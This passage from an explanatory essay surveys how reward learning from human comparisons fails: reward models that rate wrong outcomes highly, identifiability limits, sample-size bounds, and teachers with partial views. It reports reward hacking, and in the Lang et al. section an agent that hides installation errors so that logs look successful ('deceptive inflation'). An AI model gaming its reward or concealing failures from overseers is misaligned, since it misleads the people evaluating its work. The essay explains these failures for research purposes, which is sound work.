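A simulated teacher can reward the wrong thing too. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface periodically. Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, and their simulated teacher subtracted a small penalty when a game ended. The penalty was too small to outweigh the benefit of extra time for shooting enemies, so the agent never learned to surface. It scored about 500, while the same kind of agent trained on the true score reached 12,400. Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. The teacher prefers a clip worth 100 to a clip worth 10 just as it prefers a clip worth 11, so the reward model had trouble learning how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting.

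### Accurate reward models and failing robots

A reward model can accurately predict comparisons held back to test it and still be useless for training an agent, as Tien, He and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm moved its tip to a target, fed a person with a spoon, or scratched an itch on a person's arm. A simulated teacher that made no errors compared 52,326 pairs of whole trajectories per task, and the reward model received all the information it needed to work out the true reward. The table gives percentages, with success rates averaged over three runs.

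| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding | 98 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching | 93 | 1 | 97 |

In all three tasks, the failing policy received a higher total from the reward model than the policy trained on the true reward did. In the feeding task, the totals were 277 and 124. The failures were therefore not due to poor training, since the agent had learned to do what the reward model rated highly.

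In the feeding task, suppose the spoon's position is 30 when it is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −30 when it is 30 centimetres behind. The true reward for position is highest at 0 and falls in both directions. But in most of the recorded attempts the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, and a simpler rule, that a lower number is better, ranks those attempts the same way. The reward model learned something close to the simpler rule, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and then past it. The held-back comparisons could not expose the mistake because they came from the same kind of attempts.

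In the reaching task, faster arm movement was weakly correlated with better attempts, so the agent folded its arm and spun. In the scratching task, the reward model gave too much weight to two of the arm's joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results:

- Removing inputs that have nothing to do with the goal, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the reward model had misused an input that does matter. It also takes someone who knows which inputs are irrelevant.
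- In the scratching task, performance rose sharply once the reward model received an extra input stating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. An engineer has to define a proper scratch first, which is much of the work that comparisons were meant to avoid.
- Subtracting a penalty when the agent strayed from the recorded behaviour made things worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well.
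- Asking again during training, the remedy that worked in Pong, did not cure the problem. They ran 50 rounds, each adding comparisons of ten new trajectories with one another and with the old ones. Even with the smallest of their starting sets, that is at least 445 new answers per round, or more than 22,000 in all.

The last result is the most worrying, though Tien and colleagues call the test preliminary. The test may have failed partly because the teacher compared whole trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is harder to work out which steps deserve credit in a full trajectory than in a short clip. The 2017 agent learned a version of the same reaching task from 700 human comparisons of clips, made throughout its training. How simple the goal is also matters. When Tien and colleagues tried Cheetah, whose reward depends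 almost entirely on forward speed, the larger sets of comparisons gave a reward model that roughly agreed with the true one.

When a simulated teacher followed the Bradley–Terry formula and got just under 3 percent of the answers wrong, the resulting policies did far worse than those taught without errors. The reward models still predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as those trained on error-free answers, so testing their predictions did not reveal the problem.

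The reward model can also have a poorer view than the teacher. In another feeding test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the model while the teacher's answers still depended on it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way, succeeding 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the model could see the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food at all. (The 97 percent is well above the 60 percent in the table, so the two tests evidently differed in some other way.)

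One recent remedy is to ask the teacher to explain their choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a teacher who always prefers the clip in which the robot picks up a large red box over one with a small blue box. It is unclear from these choices whether size or colour matters, but a short explanation such as "it picks up the large box" resolves this. The method turns the explanation into a direction in the reward model's internal representation, splits each clip's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the model so that the first part accounts for the teacher's choice. When the researchers swapped the colours in simulated tests, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of competing methods. This is one of the more promising fixes because people with no technical training can give such reasons. But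 a program supplied the reasons in these tests, and teachers will not mention a possible failure they have not noticed.

### The wrong drawer

The failures described so far would show up in the agent's success rate, if somebody measured it, but in a 2026 case one kind of failure became more common while the success rate rose. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using a frozen reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed the wrong-drawer rate.

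Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer, a reward model related to the 2017 one, on more than a million videos, using both comparisons and labels for progress and success. A program, rather than people as in 2017, generated the comparisons, for example by ranking an expert's attempt above a failed one, or a video played forwards above the same video with a section reversed. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, so their result is evidence about learned visual rewards in general more than about human comparisons.

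The reward model rated the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that stays close to the starting policy $\pi_0$. With $r(\tau)$ for the reward of an attempt $\tau$ and $\beta$ for the strength of the pull back towards $\pi_0$, the best policy is

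$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Each kind of attempt becomes more or less common depending on its score. The table shows this for $\beta = 1$, assuming every attempt has the average score for its kind.

| Outcome | Share at the start | Average score | Multiplier $e^{r}$ | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 18% |
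| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 58% |

Attempts at both drawers become more common, and attempts that achieve nothing become rarer. The reward model only has to score the wrong drawer above the average attempt for this to happen, even if it scores the right drawer higher.

The usual accuracy check, which compares a randomly chosen success with a randomly chosen failure, misses the problem. Robometer scores the success higher in 85 percent of these pairs. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the figure is 54 percent, close to chance, but such failures are only about a sixth of the total. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that low prediction error does not guarantee good behaviour after training. By contrast, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a failure that counting successes would reveal. The reward predicted by a ready-made vision-language judge, not trained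 on comparisons, rose while the robot never solved the task.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Over 120 trials, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's record of completion. The success rates were 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the simulator's record, so the two policies looked about equally good by that measure.

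Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy a few hundred times before training, labelling the attempts, and checking whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. The check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent, as predicted. A person with no technical training could label the attempts by watching videos, but somebody first has to think of the possible failure, such as the robot choosing the wrong drawer.

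Their repair copies the simulated scene after each attempt, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and has Robometer score the new images. An open upper drawer then earns no reward. Trained this way, the physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 percent. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training. It removes only the reward for moving the wrong object, so a robot that pulled the correct drawer off its rails would still receive the full reward.

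## What can be proved about learning from comparisons

Most mathematical work on the method assumes an ideal teacher, who has a fixed reward in mind and chooses between clips exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. People follow that formula only roughly, so proofs that the method succeeds apply to them only in part. Proofs that it fails apply better, because a limit that holds even for an ideal teacher is hard to overcome by recruiting more people or asking more questions.

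### A constant that no comparison reveals

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to a table, and the teacher's reward is −1 for each step until it arrives. A direct route of 4 steps then totals −4, and a detour of 10 steps totals −10. If the reward model instead gives +1 for each step, comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal the error, because the extra 2 points per step raise both clips' totals by the same amount. But the direct route now earns 4 and the detour 10, and the robot earns the most by never arriving.

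The error does no harm when all episodes have the same length. If every episode lasts 20 steps, and the true reward is 0 for each step the robot spends standing at the table, the extra 2 points per step add 40 to both totals, giving 36 for the direct route and 30 for the detour.

Engineers can also choose the constant by convention. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps, because comparisons do not fix the reward of each step. Among rewards that fit equally well, a penalty on size favours the one closest to zero. In the cup example that would be 0 for every step, so the robot would earn the same reward for arriving as for wandering about. The paper's robot avoids this because its learned reward is added to a hand-written one with a large bonus for reaching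 the goal.

### What clips and whole trajectories determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an unlimited number of answered comparisons can determine about the reward function. They assume a finite number of states and a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known level of noise.

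Their theorem for clips implies that comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, including the constant, which seems to contradict the cup example. The proof relies on comparing a one-step clip with an empty clip, which has a reward of exactly zero because it contains no steps. If the teacher prefers the step to nothing 73 percent of the time, the step's reward is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. But nobody can sensibly ask a person to compare a video with no video. Clips of unequal length would also determine the constant, but only if people really judged that a longer clip of a robot walking contained more reward, or more penalty, than a shorter one. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting clip lengths to future work.

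Whole trajectories, from the starting state to the end, leave more open. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with 0 for the state that ends the episode, and change the reward of each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel in pairs when summed over a whole trajectory, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same for every starting state, all totals shift equally and no comparison between whole trajectories changes.

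The corridor from the studies with recruited people is an example. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ equal to minus the number of squares left, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, instead of −1 each. Walking straight to the goal then earns 0 instead of −5, and a walk with one wrong step earns −2 instead of −7. The gap is 2 points under both rewards, so no comparison of whole trajectories can tell the two rewards apart. Comparisons of clips can, because a clip of two steps forward and a clip of two steps back both earn −2 under the old reward, but earn 0 and −4 under the new one.

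This ambiguity is harmless, since potential shaping never changes which policy is best. If actions have predictable results and people compare whole trajectories that start in the same state and run to the end, the regret model and the partial return model predict the same answers, as Knox and colleagues point out. The designer then need not know which of the two models people use. Clips give more information about single steps, but the designer will misread it if the choice model is wrong.

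Comparisons do better than demonstrations when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a robot's shortcut ends on a dry floor half the time and on a wet floor otherwise. A demonstrator who takes it reveals at most the average reward. An average of 1 could mean a reward of 1 on either floor, or 11 on dry and −9 on wet. In a building where the shortcut ends on a wet floor nine times in ten, it is worth 1 under the first reward and −7 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. A single comparison between clips of the two endings distinguishes the two rewards in the example. But comparisons give no information about situations that cannot arise in the training environment.

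### Why the teacher's mistakes matter

An ideal teacher has to make mistakes. Suppose a robot can leave a table untouched, half clean or clean, and has two methods. Careful wiping always leaves the table half clean. Vigorous wiping cleans it completely 30 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it untouched.

If untouched, half-clean and clean results are worth 0, 1 and 4 points, vigorous wiping earns 1.2 on average and careful wiping earns 1. If the half-clean result is worth 3 instead, vigorous wiping still earns 1.2 but careful wiping earns 3. A teacher who makes no mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, because clean still beats half clean and half clean still beats untouched. Those answers give only the order of the results, but the best policy also depends on how far apart their values are.

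If a teacher makes errors as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, how often they prefer one clip to another shows how much more it is worth. They prefer the half-clean table to the untouched one 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 point more, and 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 points more. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons with this kind of noise determine more about the reward than error-free ones.

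The assumed noise alone therefore sets the scale of the learned reward. Suppose the formula multiplies the difference between the two totals by $\beta$, which is larger for a more consistent teacher. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so a careful teacher with mild preferences can answer just like a careless teacher with strong ones. This does no harm when there is a single teacher, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

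Assuming the wrong shape for the noise is worse. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) state in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to determine if the formula linking reward to choices is unknown, even when only two formulas are possible. Suppose people prefer half clean to untouched 73 percent of the time, clean to half clean 95 percent, and clean to untouched 98 percent. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$, the reward gaps are 1, 3 and 4 points, so vigorous wiping is better, with 1.2 points to careful wiping's 1. Under another formula, for a teacher who finds close calls harder, the same percentages could mean gaps of 2, 3 and 5 points. Careful wiping is then better, with 2 points to 1.5.

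Practical systems also have to choose how to model mistaken answers. If 94 percent of answers favour one clip, the plain formula implies a gap of about 2.8 points between the clips, while the 2017 version, which allows for random slips, implies about 4.5. Some real mistakes come from fatigue or inattention, and these don't show how much better one clip is.

Comparisons of single steps also don't determine how far ahead the agent should look. Suppose the teacher's answers show that one step is worth 1 point and another 3, and the agent can have the 1 now or the 3 ten steps later. It should wait if the discount factor is 0.99, which makes the later reward worth 2.7 now, but not if the factor is 0.8, which makes it worth 0.3. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, so the engineer makes the decision by setting the discount factor. Knox and colleagues note that this problem disappears if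 people judge by regret, because such judgments already take the future into account.

### How many comparisons are enough

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons. They assume that the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the fitted weights is then at most about

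$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2\,n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is the slope of the choice formula when one option is far better than the other. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

The slope is 0.197 for a difference of 1 point and 0.0066 for a difference of 5, so the guarantee needs nearly 900 times as many comparisons at 5 points for the same accuracy. When one clip is much better, nearly everyone picks it, so the answers hardly depend on whether it is better by 5 points or by 6. Ibarz and colleagues had the same difficulty in Seaquest.

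The formula measures error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. If no pair of clips differs in how hard the robot grips, the data contain no information about the weight on grip strength, however large $n$ is. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest asking about the pairs whose differences the earlier data cover least. This resembles choosing pairs on which several predictors disagree, a method that gave mixed results in practice.

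Wang and colleagues consider an agent that learns while it gathers experience. They put a small program between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. The program records one trajectory of a random policy, to use as a fixed yardstick.
2. It keeps a list of all the reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of some behaviour, the program checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree. If they do, it returns their value and the teacher does nothing.
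4. If they disagree, the program asks the teacher many times to compare the behaviour with the yardstick, turns the percentage of wins into a reward, and shortens the list.

With this program, the agent needs no more experience than it would with the true reward. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the agent trains. This supports the method because it means comparisons are not inherently a much poorer signal than rewards.

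The number of questions in the guarantee is another matter. For a table of $S$ states and $A$ actions, with episodes of $H$ steps, step rewards between 0 and 1, comparisons of single steps and a tolerated loss of $\epsilon$ per episode, it grows as

$$\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}.$$

For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, episodes of 20 steps, a slope of 0.2 and a tolerated loss of 2 points out of 20, the formula gives 400 million answers, ignoring the constants and logarithms it leaves out. At four seconds each, that is about 50 years of work, whereas the 2017 robots learned from 700 answers. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the reward of one square is no guide to the reward of its neighbour. Using a neural network builds in the assumption that similar situations deserve similar rewards. That assumption makes the method practical, but this guarantee does not cover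 it.

The grid has only 400 kinds of step, so the program collects roughly a million answers about each one and treats them as independent. A person who sees the same pair again will mostly repeat the earlier answer. When they discuss rankings of many items, Wang and colleagues themselves find it improbable that one evaluator would rank several copies of the same pair independently.

Later work tightens such results without removing the assumptions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses an agent that explores partly at random, and proves that its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Learning from comparisons multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ grows as the choice formula flattens out. Long trajectories make this worse, because if one $H$-step trajectory can beat another by up to a point per step, the formula's slope $\alpha$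 shrinks roughly as $e^{-H}$, which is about two billionths for 20 steps. Comparing short clips, or clips of similar quality, avoids the problem.

### Why a small error is not enough

A reward model can be right about almost everything in its data and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose a robot's recorded attempts at clearing a table consist of wiping (40 percent, worth 1 point), waving the cloth in the air (59.9 percent, worth 0), and sweeping everything onto the floor, including the crockery (0.1 percent, worth −5). If a teacher compares 700 random pairs, the chance that none of the 1,400 clips shows sweeping is about one in four. Suppose that happens and the model, with no data on sweeping, predicts a value of 2 for it because the table ends up empty.

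The model assigns the correct rewards to both clips in 99.8 percent of random pairs, and its average error is 0.007 points per attempt. An agent trained on it will sweep on every attempt and earn −5, while the recorded behaviour earned about 0.4 on average. Training makes sweeping, which was rare in the recordings, a thousand times more common, and this raises the model's average error to 7 points.

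*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contains a bound that makes this exact. Consider how much better a new policy is than the recorded behaviour. The reward model's estimate of this improvement is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{H\,C\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{H\,C}{2\alpha}\big(L(\hat r)-L(r^*)\big)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})$ is the variance, over the recorded behaviour, of the reward model's error in the total reward. $L(\hat r)$ and $L(r^*)$ are the comparison losses of the reward model and the true reward, and $\alpha$ now describes how fast the loss rises when predicted totals are wrong. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much more often the new policy takes some step than the recordings do.

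In the example, $H$ is 1, $C$ is 1,000 and the variance is 0.049, so the bound is 7.0 points. The model predicts an improvement of 1.6 and the true change is −5.4, so the error is almost as large as the bound allows. Lowering the loss helps only if $C$ stays moderate, and reinforcement learning may raise $C$ as it searches for behaviour.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not always improve the learned policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this using a choice between four actions and a particular way of sampling comparisons. In their example, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. On the same problem, a cautious method has a shortfall that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

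The cautious method subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty when less data supports it. In the table example, wiping might score $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and sweeping $2 - 5 = -3$, so the robot wipes. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover what the best policy does, but they can be sparse elsewhere.

Both halves of this result partly match experience. Tien's group found that some accurate reward models produced robots that failed, but a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour only gave their agent something else to exploit. Zhu and colleagues concede that their exact method may not work directly with a neural network, for which the size of the uncertainty is itself a guess. The alternative is to ask the teacher about new behaviour as it appears, as Wang and colleagues' program does and Christiano's team did in Pong. In the sweeping example, one honest answer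 about the new policy's clips would probably start correcting the model.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Asking again does not help when the teacher cannot see what went wrong. Lang and colleagues model a teacher who sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the total reward expected under that belief. If the standard algorithm ignores this, it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average total reward the teacher would attribute to a policy, rather than $J$, the policy's true average total.

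The two numbers differ because the teacher sometimes overestimates a trajectory and sometimes underestimates it. With $E^+$ for the average overestimate and $E^-$ for the average underestimate,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy has a higher $E^+$ and looks better. In *overjustification*, it has a lower $E^-$ and is worse, so the agent has given up real performance to make a good impression. "Deceptive" refers to the false belief and does not require the agent to intend it.

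Deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur if the same events always produce the same view, the trained policy maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and the truly best policy maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof uses the equation $J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. This requires a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification, or both.

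In the main example, an agent installs software and the teacher reads the log. The first package always installs and earns 1 point. The second earns 10 points if it installs and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses 6 points. If the log mentions only the first package, the teacher can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

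Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and the teacher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that an ambiguous log hides a failure. To the teacher, such a log looks worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$. An agent that suppresses errors therefore seems to earn $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$, though it really earns 3. The right-hand columns of the table show the case where the installation succeeds one time in ten and the teacher thinks the probability of a hidden failure is 0.9.

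| Policy | Even odds: true value | Even odds: how it looks | Poor odds: true value | Poor odds: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first package | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try the second, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the second, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has even odds of succeeding, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. A teacher whose suspicion was above 5/6 would have prevented this. When the odds are poor, a very suspicious teacher causes the other failure. The best policy is then to stop, but stopping looks like a concealed failure, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, without hiding the errors. Telling teachers to be more suspicious in every case therefore does not solve the problem.

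The grasping robot that hovered in front of the camera fits the definition of deceptive inflation, and the remedy was to improve the view. But the theorem does not give the size of the loss, which is only half a point out of 3.5 in the even-odds case. It also assumes unlimited answers and an agent that fully optimises the learned reward.

Lang and colleagues also find that some uncertainty about the rewards can remain even if the algorithm knows exactly what the teacher believes after each view. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the teacher's answers determine only an average reward for the two cases. If the teacher considers them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the answers as well as 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. Under the second pair of rewards, the agent should always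 suppress errors. In four small tests with a simulated teacher, a learner that knew the teacher's beliefs found the best policy in three, while the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

A teacher who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would make no error on average, so $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Knowing how agents tend to fail therefore helps even when the teacher can't see the behaviour well, and non-experts probably know less about this than the people who built the system.

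### When no reward fits the teacher

All the results above assume that some reward function explains the teacher's choices, but Wang and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1969 in which people's preferences were circular. Suppose a teacher prefers a fast attempt to a careful one, a careful one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a fast one, each two times out of three. No three reward values can reproduce these preferences, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits them best when all three values are equal.

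The agent still has a sensible target, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy that the teacher prefers to any other at least half the time. Here that policy picks one of the three styles at random. Compared with the fast style, it is equally likely to tie, lose or win, so the teacher prefers it exactly half the time. Such a policy always exists, by the same argument that guarantees a solution to rock-paper-scissors. It can be found by training two copies of the agent against each other and rewarding whichever one the teacher prefers. However, people may not want a robot that changes its style at random.

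Another approach keeps the reward and limits how far teachers may stray from it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers several imperfect teachers whose total deviation over all of training stays within a budget $\omega$. Its upper and lower bounds on the reward lost during learning scale in the same way with $\omega$, so no algorithm could avoid that part of the loss. A fixed budget can cover occasional slips by a few people. But the Atari contractors who marked down every death in Montezuma's Revenge consistently departed from the game's score in the same direction, so their total deviation would have kept growing with every batch of questions.
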